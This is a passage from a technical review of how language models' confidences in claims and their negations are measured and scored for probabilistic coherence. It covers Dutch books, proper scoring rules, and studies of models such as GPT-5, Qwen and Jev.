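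Reasoning can also improve the confidences themselves. Matta and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompts of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They compared its confidence in the answer to a two-step question with the product of its confidences in the steps. The two should be equal. The average gap between them fell from 0.244 to 0.144 with the added prompt, but the gap between the model's confidences for two wordings of the same question barely changed, from 0.498 to 0.488. Reasoning seems to have helped the model connect one question to another without making it less sensitive to phrasing.

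**Temperature.** Before sampling, the software turns the model's raw score for each token, x, into a probability:

p_k = e^(x_k / T) / Σ_i e^(x_i / T)

T is the *temperature*, which the user sets. Low values exaggerate the differences between tokens, and high values reduce them. When "yes" and "no" are the only options, temperature raises the odds of "yes" to the power 1/T. This changes the checker's 0.7 and 0.6 as follows.

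| Temperature | Share of "yes" to A | Share of "yes" to not A | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.845 | 0.692 | 1.537 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.600 | 1.300 |
| 2 | 0.604 | 0.551 | 1.155 |

If a model's confidences in a claim and its negation add up to 1 at one temperature, as 0.7 and 0.3 do, they add up to 1 at every temperature, because the odds of the two statements remain each other's inverse. Temperature changes only the size of a violation, so results from different temperatures are not comparable. A very high temperature would make almost any model look coherent, since every confidence approaches 0.5.

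Another common setting, top-p, limits sampling to the smallest group of tokens whose total probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 will say "yes" every time. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and no top-p cut-off. Matta and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, so their shares are likely to be more extreme than the model's own probabilities.

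**Repeats.** Identical requests don't always give identical answers. Li and colleagues asked Jev every question twice, and the answers differed by 0.012 on average. To estimate how much incoherence this noise could cause, they took the average difference between a pair's sums in the two rounds and divided it by √2, because the difference between two equally noisy readings is √2 times as large as the noise in one. The result was 0.013, about a fifth of Jev's average error of 0.064 on negated pairs. Averaging the two rounds reduced that error only to 0.063. Averaging repeats reduces random noise but doesn't correct a consistent bias towards "yes".

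### Is the number a degree of belief?

Philosophers call a degree of belief a *credence*. Whether a language model has any depends partly on what a belief is, and Hofweber and colleagues start from the idea that beliefs are supposed to be true. Falsely believing that you are head chef at a French restaurant is a mistake in a way that imagining it is not. The internal states of a base model are supposed to help it predict text. If a simple but false picture of the world predicted the text better than a true one, the false picture would serve that purpose. Hofweber and colleagues therefore conclude that these states are not beliefs, though they grant without argument that the states represent the world.

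Further training can change what a model's states are for. When human raters reward truthful answers, truth may become the standard for judging the states that produce those answers. Hofweber and colleagues think that a camera feed, or training text chosen because it is true, could have the same effect. They therefore apply the complement rule to models tuned for truthfulness but not to base models.

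They still have to cross the gap between strings and propositions that Asher and Bhar pointed out. Their bridge is the *Minimal Assent Connection*. Ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of every way of agreeing, from "yes" to "I couldn't agree more". Do the same for every way of disagreeing. The model's credence in p is then

cr(p) = assent / (assent + dissent).

The first-token formula is a practical approximation to this. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately left the complement rule out of the definition so that a model could have incoherent credences and be criticized for them.

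Keeling and Street consider almost the same ratio and reject it because it leaves out replies such as "probably" and "unlikely", which express an attitude to the claim as much as "yes" does. They see no obvious way to combine a 70% chance of "yes" with a 12% chance of "probably" into one number. Hofweber and colleagues exclude such phrases to check separately whether a model that says "I am certain" has a high credence. In practice, the choice makes little difference when the model is instructed to answer in one word. Qwen's median share on permitted answers is 0.968, and at that share a reading of 0.70 would stay between 0.68 and 0.71 however the other replies were counted.

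Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" ask the same thing but can produce different probabilities, and there is no reason to prefer either question for measuring a credence. Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have credences, but they find the evidence inconclusive and doubt that current methods would measure them accurately. When a model writes its confidence as a number, that number is one of several it might have produced. Nobody has explained why the frequency of an answer across samples should match the model's credence in it, even at the right temperature.

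On this sceptical view, the confidence number is a product of the method used to read it. Li and colleagues partly favour this view, because Qwen's written numbers and its first-token probabilities broke the complement rule in opposite directions. If the model had a single set of incoherent credences, at least one of those methods measured them inaccurately.

The editor can accept all of this and still object to 0.7 and 0.6, because those numbers cause the same trouble whether the fault lies in a belief or in a measurement. Matta and colleagues also argue that either fault rules out uses that depend on the numbers being coherent probabilities. The sceptical view does affect the remedy, since a better readout might fix the numbers without changing the model.

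### What an incoherent pair refutes

The two readings will sum to one if the model's beliefs are coherent and the readout reports them faithfully. If they don't sum to one, at least one of these assumptions is false, but we can't tell which from the readings alone. The checker's 0.7 and 0.6 could be a faithful report of incoherent beliefs, or they could come from coherent beliefs of 0.55 and 0.45 and a readout that adds 0.15 to every "yes". Readings that do sum to one don't confirm either assumption, because a readout that subtracts 0.15 from every "yes" would turn incoherent beliefs of 0.7 and 0.6 into readings of 0.55 and 0.45.

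Matta and colleagues propose testing the readout separately. A faithful readout should give the same confidence when only the wording of the question or answer changes. If it passes that test and the confidences still conflict, they attribute the conflict to the model's beliefs. Their own case is incomplete by this standard. They measured confidence by counting sampled answers and attributed the conflicts they found to the model itself, even though this readout gave confidences that differed by 0.163 on average between paraphrases. Some of that difference could be noise from drawing only 16 answers, but the same noise would affect the conflicts.

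The paraphrase test also misses some faults. A readout that adds 0.15 to every "yes" passes the test because it adds the same amount to every paraphrase, but it makes every pair of a claim and its negation incoherent. Comparing readouts with different weaknesses is another check. If first-token probabilities, written numbers and a probe all put a claim and its negation too high by similar amounts, a fault in the model becomes more likely, although a lean towards "yes" from training could still affect all three.

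## Scoring a pair of answers

Once a tester has a confidence for a claim and another for its negation, the simplest score is the distance between their sum and 1. This *pair deviation* is

d = P(A) + P(not A) − 1.

The encyclopedia checker's 0.7 and 0.6 give d = +0.30. A positive deviation means that the model's total confidence in the two statements is too high, and a negative one means that it is too low.

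A test contains many pairs, which can be combined in several ways. Suppose the checker gives these answers about four sentences, and the tester then asks every question again.

| Sentence | Claim | Negation | Pair deviation | Both on the same side of 0.5? | Logit-scale deviation | Sum when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | +0.30 | Yes | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.30 | Yes | 1.25 | 0.73 |
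| 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 | No | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.01 | −0.10 | No | 2.50 | 0.91 |

The *signed mean* of the four deviations is 0, although every pair breaks the complement rule, because the positive and negative deviations cancel. It measures only a general lean towards "yes" or "no". The *mean absolute pair deviation* ignores the signs and comes to 0.20. Reporting both helps show whether the pairs are off in the same direction, since the two measures then have the same size. Jev's average sum of 1.054 gives a signed mean of 0.054, close to its average error of 0.064, so most of its error is a consistent lean towards "yes".

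The *same-side rate* is the share of pairs with both confidences above 0.5 or both below it, which is 50% here. It matters most to an editor who turns confidences into verdicts, because the checker accepts both statements or rejects both in these pairs. A pair with a small deviation can count as same-side while a pair with a much larger one doesn't. For example, 0.51 and 0.51 count with a deviation of only 0.02, but 0.99 and 0.49 don't, despite a deviation of 0.48.

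The *logit-scale deviation* compares odds instead of probabilities. The logit of p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds, and the logit of 1 − p is the same number with the opposite sign. The logits of a coherent pair therefore sum to 0, and the score is the distance from 0:

|logit P(A) + logit P(not A)|.

The confidences for sentences 3 and 4 both miss a sum of 1 by 0.10, but sentence 4 scores much worse on this scale. Its confidence of 0.89 in the claim gives odds of about 8 to 1 in the claim's favor, while its 0.01 for the negation implies odds of 99 to 1 in the claim's favor. Logits are infinite at 0 and 1, so Li and colleagues first raised any confidence below 0.01 to 0.01 and lowered any above 0.99 to 0.99. With limits of 0.05 and 0.95 instead, the score for sentence 4 would fall from 2.50 to 0.85.

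The *noise floor* is the estimate, described earlier for Jev, of the error that random variation alone would cause. With S₁ and S₂ for a pair's sums in the two rounds, it is

mean of |S₁ − S₂| / √2.

The sums in the example differ by 0.02, 0.03, 0.00 and 0.01, an average of 0.015, so the floor is about 0.011. The checker's 0.20 is far above the floor.

### A sure loss at 0.7 and 0.6

A Dutch book is a set of bets at someone's stated probabilities that loses them money whatever happens. To construct one against the checker, we treat each confidence as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true, and require the checker to buy or sell at those prices. If the prices are 0.70 for A and 0.60 for not A, a gambler sells the checker half a ticket on each for a total of 0.65. Exactly one of the statements is true, so the gambler pays out 0.50 and keeps 0.15. If the prices were 0.40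 and 0.30, the gambler would buy half a ticket on each for a total of 0.35 and collect 0.50, again gaining 0.15.

In general, let p and q be the confidences in A and not A. Let b and c be the numbers of tickets the gambler buys on each, with negative numbers for sales. The gambler's profit is

b(1 − p) − cq if A is true, and

−bp + c(1 − q) if A is false.

When b and c are equal, both lines come to −bd. The gambler could make this as large as they liked by trading more tickets, so a useful score needs a limit on the total traded, |b| + |c| ≤ 1. Trading half a ticket on each statement then guarantees a profit of |d| / 2, which is 0.15 for the checker.

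Unequal bets can't guarantee a profit above |d| / 2. If the profit when A is true has weight w = p − d/2 and the profit when A is false has weight 1 − w, their weighted average is −(d/2)(b + c), which is at most |d| / 2 under the limit on stakes. Since w equals (1 + p − q) / 2, it lies between 0 and 1, so the smaller profit can't exceed this average. For example, a gambler who sells the checker 0.6 of a ticket on A and 0.4 of a ticket on not A gains 0.26 if A is false but only 0.06 if A is true.

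Limiting the number of tickets is one of several conventions. In *Two Measures of Incoherence* (1998), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane divide the sure loss by the amount that one side of the bet puts in escrow, and their *Measures of incoherence* (2002) adds a neutral viewpoint. If each side's escrow is the most it could lose on each bet, the checker puts up 0.65 and the gambler 0.35, so the same loss of 0.15 is 23% of the checker's escrow and 43% of the gambler's. Two papers can therefore report different "sure losses" for identical answers.

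### Many events at once

For a single pair, the Dutch book gives nothing that the absolute deviation doesn't. It is more useful when a tester asks about many related events. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, builds a test on a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, which states that a set of confidences is coherent exactly when no Dutch book against it exists. The score is the largest profit that a gambler can guarantee:

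L = max over b of min over j of Σ_i b_i (M_ij − p_i), with Σ_i |b_i| ≤ 1.

Here p_i is the model's confidence in event i, and b_i is the number of tickets on it. M_ij is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise, and the outcomes j cover every logically possible combination of events. This is a linear program, an optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. For one claim and its negation, there are two outcomes, and L is |d| / 2.

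Andrews and Sarkar prove that L also measures distance from coherence, meaning the smallest number x such that changing each confidence by at most x can make them all coherent. For example, the checker's answers become coherent if each falls by 0.15.

One of their examples involves no negation. They divided a share's return by its usual day-to-day variation, and a model gave a confidence of 0.4000 that the result would fall between −1 and 0, 0.3833 that it would fall between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would fall between −1 and 1. The third number should be the sum of the first two, 0.7833. A gambler who buys a third of a ticket on each of the narrow ranges and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one gains 0.0111 whatever the share does. A test that used only claims and their negations could miss this inconsistency.

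L is awkward to compare across tests for two reasons. Adding questions can raise L but never lower it, so a longer test tends to make a model look worse. L also depends on the worst conflict, not the average one. For example, if the four sentences in the table are logically unrelated, L for all eight answers together is 0.15, half the largest deviation, while the average of the four separate scores is 0.10.

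### The cost in accuracy

As shown earlier, replacing 0.7 and 0.6 with 0.55 and 0.45, the nearest coherent pair, improves the Brier score whether A is true or false. The improvement is 0.045 in both cases, and there is a geometric reason. Plot the confidence in A across the page and the confidence in not A up it. The coherent pairs form a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and those two end points are also the two possible truths. The Brier score is the squared distance from the model's pair to the true end point. By Pythagoras, that squared distance is the sum of two parts: the squared distance from the pair to the line, and the squared distance along the line to the end point. Moving straight to the line removes the first part and leaves the second unchanged. The saving is therefore

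(d/2)² + (d/2)² = d²/2,

whichever statement is true. Doubling the deviation quadruples the saving.

*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007; journal version 2009) proves a general version of this result, which de Finetti had established for the Brier score. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting the probability they actually hold. Under any continuous proper rule, every incoherent set of confidences has a coherent alternative that scores better however the facts turn out, and no coherent set has such an alternative.

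The condition matters because a rule that is not proper may not reward coherence. Absolute error, for instance, is not proper, because a forecaster who thinks an event 60% likely expects an error of 0.48 if they announce 0.60, but only 0.47 if they announce 0.65. Under this rule the checker gains nothing from becoming coherent. Answers of 0.7 for A and 0.6 for its negation have the same total error as answers of 0.55 and 0.45, which is 0.9 if A is true and 1.1 if it is false.

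The theorem doesn't make every coherent pair better than every incoherent one. If A is true, the coherent pair 0.1 and 0.9 has a Brier score of 1.62, far worse than the checker's 0.45. Which coherent pair improves on the original in both cases also depends on the scoring rule. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use the logarithm of the probability given to the truth. For a claim and its negation, the largest guaranteed improvement is

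−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

For answers of 0.7 and 0.6, this improvement is 0.095, and the coherent pair that achieves it is about 0.555 and 0.445. Paleka and colleagues describe the improvement as a trader's profit against a market maker who adjusts prices after each trade, which keeps the profit finite without a limit on stakes. They count a pair as inconsistent if the profit is at least 0.01, roughly the value for 0.5 and 0.6. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 score 0.057, nearly six times as much as 0.5 and 0.6, although the pair deviation is 0.10 in size for both.

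### When a score misleads

A model that answers close to 0 or 1 can look coherent because even a large difference in odds is a small difference in probability near the ends of the scale. If the model gives a claim 0.99 and its negation 0.03, the implied odds for the claim are 99 to 1 and about 32 to 1. These differ by a factor of about three, but the pair deviation is only 0.02. Confidences of 0.75 and 0.50 imply odds of 3 to 1 and 1 to 1, which also differ by a factor of three, but the deviation is 0.25.

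The logit scale corrects for this, though it depends on where one limits the extremes. Paleka and colleagues also use another correction. They imagine a consistent forecaster who estimates each probability by running many simulations and counting how often the event happens. Such counts vary less when the probability is near 0 or 1, so a given deviation is harder to put down to chance there. Their score divides the deviation by the variation one would expect:

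|d| / √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + 0.001).

The 0.001 prevents division by zero. For 0.50 and 0.60 the score is 0.14, and for 0.89 and 0.01 it is 0.30.

A tester can instead compare two models only on claims about which they are similarly confident. Li and colleagues found 253 pairs in which Jev's and Qwen's confidence in the claim differed by no more than 0.10. On these pairs, Jev's mean absolute deviation fell to 0.028, while Qwen's was still 0.257. The gap of 0.229 was the same as across all 480 pairs, so extreme answers don't explain why Jev did better.

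Random variation between repeats inflates the mean absolute deviation, because errors in opposite directions don't cancel when we take absolute values. The noise floor shows how much of the score this could explain, but subtracting it would usually overcorrect. When a model has a steady bias much larger than its noise, the noise raises some deviations and lowers others by similar amounts, so the average barely changes.

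Averaging the answers before scoring them is safer, because it can't raise the absolute deviation or the guaranteed profit compared with scoring each round separately and then averaging the scores. But it can't help much if the answers hardly vary. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, each question five times and got identical answers to 95% of the questions, so averaging improved its coherence only modestly.

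If a model gives probabilities to two decimals, rounding can shift each by up to 0.005, so a pair deviation of up to 0.01 may come from rounding alone. Repeating the question won't reveal this error if the model rounds the same way every time.

A test with double negatives needs scores by label as well as an overall average. Suppose a model reads "not contradiction" as "entailment", the mistake described earlier. Its confidences in "contradiction" and "not contradiction" then sum to 1 minus its confidence in "neutral". The pair deviation is negative, and it is furthest below zero when the model is most confident in "neutral". A tester can look for that pattern, and can also rescore the test without the affected labels, as Li and colleagues did.

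### The C1 study

Extreme answers also affected the results of Matta and colleagues, who designed a set of tests called C1 to show that calibrated confidences aren't necessarily usable as probabilities. C1 compares rival answers to the same question, and questions where a right answer to one is supposed to imply a right answer to another. Its results are about coherence in general. They aren't pair deviations, because C1 never tests a model on both a claim and its negation.

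The main experiment used Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model with 30 billion parameters. For the test of rival answers, Matta and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 1,500 short factual questions. They measured the model's confidence in each answer with three of the readouts described earlier: a written number, a token probability (from asking whether the answer is "True" or "False"), and agreement (the share of the 16 answers that mean the same thing).

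Each question has one right answer, so the confidences in all its possible answers should sum to 1. The sum missed 1 by 5.055 on average when the model wrote its confidence as a number, and by 4.132 when confidence was measured by token probabilities. Deviations this large are possible because a question can have up to 16 rival answers. If six answers each get a confidence near 1, their confidences sum to almost 6, whereas the confidences in a claim and its negation sum to at most 2. When confidence is measured by agreement, the shares sum to 1 by construction, so a model can't fail this test.

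A sum above 1 is clear evidence of incoherence, but a sum below 1 is not, since the remaining probability may belong to answers the model didn't give. For example, a small Llama model's written confidences had an average deviation of 1.000 and a calibration error of 0.000. A model would get those results by giving every answer a confidence of 0 and being wrong every time, which isn't necessarily incoherent.

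For implied questions, Matta and colleagues used questions that take two steps to answer. "In which country was the bridge's designer born?" requires finding the designer and then the designer's birthplace. They argue that a model's confidence in its answer to the whole question should never exceed its confidence in the second step once it has the right answer to the first. When confidence was measured by agreement, the model broke this rule on 31.0% of questions. The rate was 4.9% for readouts that cluster near certainty, which Matta and colleagues attribute to confidence having little room to rise at the top of the scale. In smaller tests of five other models, the rate measured by agreement ranged from 14% to 40%.

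Some of these violations may not be incoherent. Suppose a model is 90% sure that Smith designed the bridge and certain that Smith was born in Scotland. It should then be at least 90% sure that the designer was born in Scotland. If the tester tells it that the designer was Jones, about whom it knows little, its confidence should drop, perhaps to 50%. C1 counts this as a violation, although a coherent model would answer the same way. The same objection applies to the test that multiplies the confidences in the two steps, because a model can reach its final answer through a wrong first step.

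Sampling noise may account for more of the violations. If a model's true confidence is the same in both questions, two sets of 16 answers will often differ by chance, and about half of those differences will look like violations. Matta and colleagues reply that the violations they found don't shrink as the number of samples grows. They cite the gap between paraphrases, which rose from 0.438 with 4 answers to 0.508 with 16, but that check doesn't cover implied questions.

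The study's main conclusion is that better calibration does not ensure coherence. Agreement was the best-calibrated readout, but it still showed violations on almost a third of the two-step questions. Matta and colleagues measured calibration error by sorting answers into 20 bands of confidence and taking a weighted root-mean-square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy. The error was 0.251 for agreement, 0.778 for written numbers and 0.700 for token probabilities. Agreement was also much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. With ties counted as half, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 82.5% of the time, against 55.9% for written numbers and 59.6% for token probabilities.

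They also studied two changes that lower calibration error. One was reinforcement learning from human feedback. They compared a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with Nemotron, a version that had received more of this training. Nemotron's calibration error was lower, at 0.325 compared with 0.365, but its average gap between the confidence in a two-step answer and the product of the confidences in its steps was 15% larger. The ability to separate right answers from wrong ones also fell to chance.

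The other change was asking a smaller Llama model to think step by step. This cut calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212 and narrowed the gap in the product test by 41%, but did not much reduce the model's sensitivity to paraphrase. Given the narrower gap, the claim in the paper's abstract that such changes leave structural violations "unchanged" is too strong. Lower calibration error did not eliminate the violations, however, since a gap of 0.144 remained. Both comparisons used only 200 questions per task and a single model family each.

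## What tests of current and earlier models have found

Two studies from 2026 measured how far the sum of a model's confidences in a claim and its complement was from 1. The average distance was 0.00004 for GPT-5 and 0.293 for Qwen3.8-27B. GPT-5 forecast election results with its default level of reasoning and wrote its answers as whole percentages. Qwen classified texts with its reasoning turned off, and researchers took its confidence from next-token probabilities. Older tests mostly found large deviations and several newer ones found small ones, but few experiments change one of these conditions at a time.

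### Tests from 2023 to 2025

In 2023, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 one-sentence forecasting questions. Paleka and colleagues, who built on that work, report that both models were inconsistent even on simple checks such as negation.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, borrowed a method from psychology. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of LLaMA-2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They then combined the answers in ways that should come to 0, for example

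P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B).

The results depended on the balance of plus and minus signs, as they do with people. Combinations with equal numbers of each came out close to 0, and the deviation from 0 grew with the number of extra plus signs. Larger models deviated less than smaller ones in both families, but no model was coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the models behave like a judge who imagines N cases, counts how often the event happens, and mixes the count with a starting assumption of 0.5. If θ is the underlying probability and β the strength of the assumption, the average answer is

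(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β).

With N = 8 and β = 1, a probability of 0.2 becomes 0.26 and one of 0.8 becomes 0.74. Each answer contains an extra β / (N + 2β), here 0.1, which is why it matters when a sum adds more answers than it subtracts. The two answers still sum to 1, because the pull towards 0.5 raises one as much as it lowers the other. A model could therefore have this kind of incoherence and still satisfy the complement rule, which Zhu and Griffiths didn't test directly.

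Paleka and colleagues tested whether models' confidence in a claim and in its negation add up, as one of ten logical checks. They ran eight models, from Llama 3.1 8B to OpenAI's o1-preview, on 500 sets of questions per check, except o1-preview, which got 50 because of its cost. The questions came from prediction markets and news articles, and covered events after the models' training data ended. Another language model wrote each negation, and a further model call rejected any negation whose resolution criteria didn't negate those of the original question.

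Forecasters that were more consistent on average across the ten checks also had better Brier scores. Consistency on some checks, such as those on conditional probabilities, had a correlation above 0.9 with accuracy, while consistency on others was a poor predictor of it. Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters that did worse than answering 0.5 to everything, because including them would have made the correlation look stronger.

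The most detailed results on negation from this period come from Freedman and Toni, who used the generated claims described earlier. They had each model write its confidence five times and averaged the results. The table gives the share of pairs in which the confidences in a claim and its negation summed to less than 0.9 or more than 1.1.

| Model | Asked directly | Asked to think step by step |
|---|---|---|
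| Llama 3 8B | 94.2% | 93.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83.2% | 84.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.5% | 82.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 66.2% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.9% | 52.9% |
| Average | 72.1% | 72.7% |

Thinking step by step barely changed the average, but it made Llama 3.1 worse and Gemma better. The two OpenAI models did best, which Freedman and Toni take as a sign that larger models are more coherent. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 did much better than Llama 3 at the same size, and Gemma 2 did much worse than the older and smaller Gemma. GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o mini, but this may be chance, since the researchers tested GPT-4o on only 100 pairs instead of 400.

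Some of the failures may also come from the claims, if the manual checks missed any negations with a gap like the one in the example about left-handed people.

### Jev and Qwen on the same 480 pairs

Li and colleagues compared Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities, with Qwen on 160 items. A hundred of these came from ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged how each hypothesis relates to a premise. In one item, the premise says that routine screening will require emergency doctors to feel responsible for addressing substance abuse, and the hypothesis says that routine screening has no impact on preventing substance abuse. Sixty annotators called this a contradiction, 37 called it neutral and three called it entailment. The other 60 items were medical research questions from PubMedQA, each given with the passages of a paper but not its conclusion.

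Each item has exactly one correct label out of three. Li and colleagues asked in separate requests whether each label was right and whether it was not right, which gave three pairs of questions per item and 480 pairs in all.

| | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, written number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute pair deviation | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.055 to 0.072 | 0.270 to 0.316 | 0.098 to 0.148 |
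| Average sum | 1.054 | 0.736 | 1.054 |
| Pairs off by more than 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs with "yes" to both | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" to both | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in two out of five pairs when judged by its first-token probabilities. When it wrote its confidence as a number, it more often accepted both. The sum of the two written numbers differed from 1 by more than 0.1 less often than the sum of Jev's probabilities did, but those errors were large, so the average deviation was almost twice as high.

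Jev's advantage over the first-token readout was just as large on pairs where the two had similar confidence in the claim. On the 191 pairs where both gave the claim a confidence between 0.1 and 0.9, their average deviations differed by 0.232. Jev's answers were also informative, since the label it rated highest matched the reference answer for 63.8% of items, compared with 56.3% for Qwen.

The average confidence for each question form helps to locate the errors. The probabilities of the three labels must sum to 1, so a coherent model's confidence in "the label is X" averages 1/3, whichever labels are right. Its confidence in "the label is not X" averages 2/3, as does its confidence in "the label is either Y or Z".

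| Question | Coherent average | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, written number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label is X | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.238 | 0.342 |
| The label is not X | 0.667 | 0.674 | 0.498 | 0.713 |
| The label is either Y or Z | 0.667 | 0.624 | 0.435 | Not asked |

For both Jev and Qwen's written numbers, confidence in a claim and in its negation adds up to 1.054 on average, but the sums alone don't show which of the two is too high. Jev is too confident in the plain claims, while its average for the negations is nearly right. Qwen's written numbers are nearly right for the plain claims and too high for the negations.

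Qwen's first-token confidence is below the coherent average for all three forms, and furthest below it for "either Y or Z", which contains no "not". Most of the problem therefore seems to lie in how this readout handles statements that cover several possibilities. The clearest case is the label "entailment". Qwen's confidence averaged 0.11 that the label applied and 0.42 that it did not, although the two should sum to 1.

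The two models also fail on different items. Jev's average deviation was 0.142 when its confidence in the claim was within 0.2 of 0.5, but only 0.018 when its confidence was at least 0.4 from 0.5. For Qwen's first-token readout, the averages were 0.296 and 0.272, so it was about as incoherent when confident as when unsure. Its deviations tended to be larger on ChaosNLI items where human annotators disagreed more (a rank correlation of 0.45). Li and colleagues found no such association for Jev.

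Other tests of Jev had similar results. Li and colleagues cite Jevify, an audit that used 4,749 families of related questions. It found a sure loss of 0.081 for Jev and 0.141 to 0.205 for open language models without special tuning. But another audit found pairs of complementary claims for which Jev's probabilities added up to anywhere from 0.71 to 1.42.

The study by Li and colleagues is small, covering two English datasets, both with three labels, and one wording of each question form. They tested a single ordinary language model with reasoning turned off, and they accept that larger models or reasoning might do better. They added the breakdown by question form after the main analysis, so it is exploratory. Both datasets are public, and 19 of the medical items belong to a suite on which TypeSafe may have tuned or evaluated Jev. The gap between the models was about the same on those 19 items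 as on the other medical items.

### GPT-5 and people on the same questions

Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, reused a survey that Huang and colleagues had run shortly before the 2020 US presidential election. Participants judged how likely Donald Trump and Joe Biden were to win particular states, alone and in combination. Imannezhad and colleagues gave GPT-5 a persona matching each of 553 participants, such as a 54-year-old woman with a bachelor's degree living in Ohio. GPT-5 answered the same 78 questions in each persona, using whole numbers from 0 to 100. They told it to respond as if the result were still unknown.

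To test the complement rule, the researchers added the chance that Trump would win a state to the chance that Biden would win it. GPT-5's sums differed from 1 by 0.00004 on average, and people's differed by 0.248. Each persona judged three states, which makes 1,659 pairs, so GPT-5's errors total about seven percentage points. Since the answers were whole percentages, only a handful of pairs can have differed from 1.

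This test was easier for GPT-5 than Li and colleagues' test for two reasons. First, although "Biden wins Ohio" isn't strictly the negation of "Trump wins Ohio", the question makes the link obvious to anyone who knows that only two candidates had a chance. Second, and more importantly, the prompt always included GPT-5's last seven questions and answers. The six questions about a single candidate and state came first, so GPT-5 could always see its answer about one candidate when it answered about the other. The result shows that GPT-5 can make its answers add up when it sees the earlier ones, which is different from giving answers that add up when it can't see them.

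Imannezhad and colleagues used the window to imitate human working memory. They doubt that its length matters much, but they didn't test other lengths. The survey gave people a similar opportunity to make their answers add up by asking about both candidates in the same block of questions, but their answers were still far from adding up.

GPT-5 also had information about who won in 2020. To check whether this helped it follow the complement rule, the researchers asked 100 personas about the Democratic and Republican candidates in 2028 instead. Deviations from the rule didn't change significantly.

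Even so, GPT-5 wasn't coherent in general. In 18.8% of its judgments about two events together, it rated the combination as more likely than one of the events alone, which can't be true. People made the same error in 58.5% of theirs.

#### What psychology would predict

A human deviation of 0.248 is surprisingly large. *Support theory*, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, says that people judge a possibility by weighing the support for it against the support for its alternative:

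P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Exchanging A and B gives two fractions that sum to 1, so people should roughly satisfy the complement rule. With three or more possibilities, their judgments should sum to more than 1, because someone judging one possibility compares it with "all the rest" and gives that unspecified remainder less support than they would give its parts separately.

Suppose a bridge opened in 1931, 1932 or 1933, and a judge gives each year a support of 1. If the judge gives "one of the other two years" a support of 1.5 instead of 2, each year gets a probability of 1 / (1 + 1.5) = 0.4. The probabilities of the three years then sum to 1.2, although the probabilities of each year and its complement sum to 1.

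Imannezhad and colleagues cite experiments in which people came close to the complement rule when the task was transparent and the negation explicit, and others in which people failed to follow it when the negation was implicit. The election survey also left the negation implicit, since respondents had to recognize for themselves that a win for Biden was a loss for Trump. GPT-5's lead over people may therefore be smaller when the negation is explicit.

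Jev's confidences partly match the human pattern. Its confidences in the three labels summed to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items, while its confidences in a label and its negation summed to 1.054. Qwen's first-token confidences in the three labels summed to only 0.71. Support theory also predicts that people find a possibility more likely once someone lists its parts, but neither model showed this effect.

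The formula that Zhu and Griffiths used can also produce the human pattern. It pulls probabilities towards 0.5, which cancels out when two complementary statements are added but raises three probabilities of 1/3 to 0.367 each when N is 8 and β is 1, for a total of 1.1. Jev's averages of 0.380 for single labels and 0.624 for "either Y or Z" fit this, as both are about 0.045 closer to 0.5 than a coherent model's would be. Its average of 0.674 for "not X" doesn't fit. The pull might explain why the probabilities of Jev's three labels sum to more than 1, but something about "not" would then have to offset it.

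### Newer models in separate sessions

*Latent Coherence* tested seven models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The models answered each question in a separate call, so they could not adjust one answer to fit another. The simple checks added up a model's probabilities for a statement and its negation, or for all the possible states of an unknown cause, such as three faults in a pump. Across all these checks, each model's median distance between the sum and 1 was between 0.000 and 0.020.

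A median can hide occasional large errors, and pooling the checks hides the result for negation alone. But these models came close to sums of 1 without seeing their earlier answers, so seeing those answers can't be the only reason models do well.

They did worse on a harder test. A model read, for example, three sources' reports on whether a textile plant would close, along with their track records. It gave the probability that the plant would close, the probability that one source was careful, and the probability of closure if that source was careful and if it was careless. With the correct numbers, these fit together as

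0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

On average, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed by 1.5 percentage points from the totals implied by its other answers, and Claude Haiku 5.5's differed by 6.1. Passing the complement rule is weak evidence that a model can keep a longer chain of probabilities consistent.

#### Fifteen models on share returns

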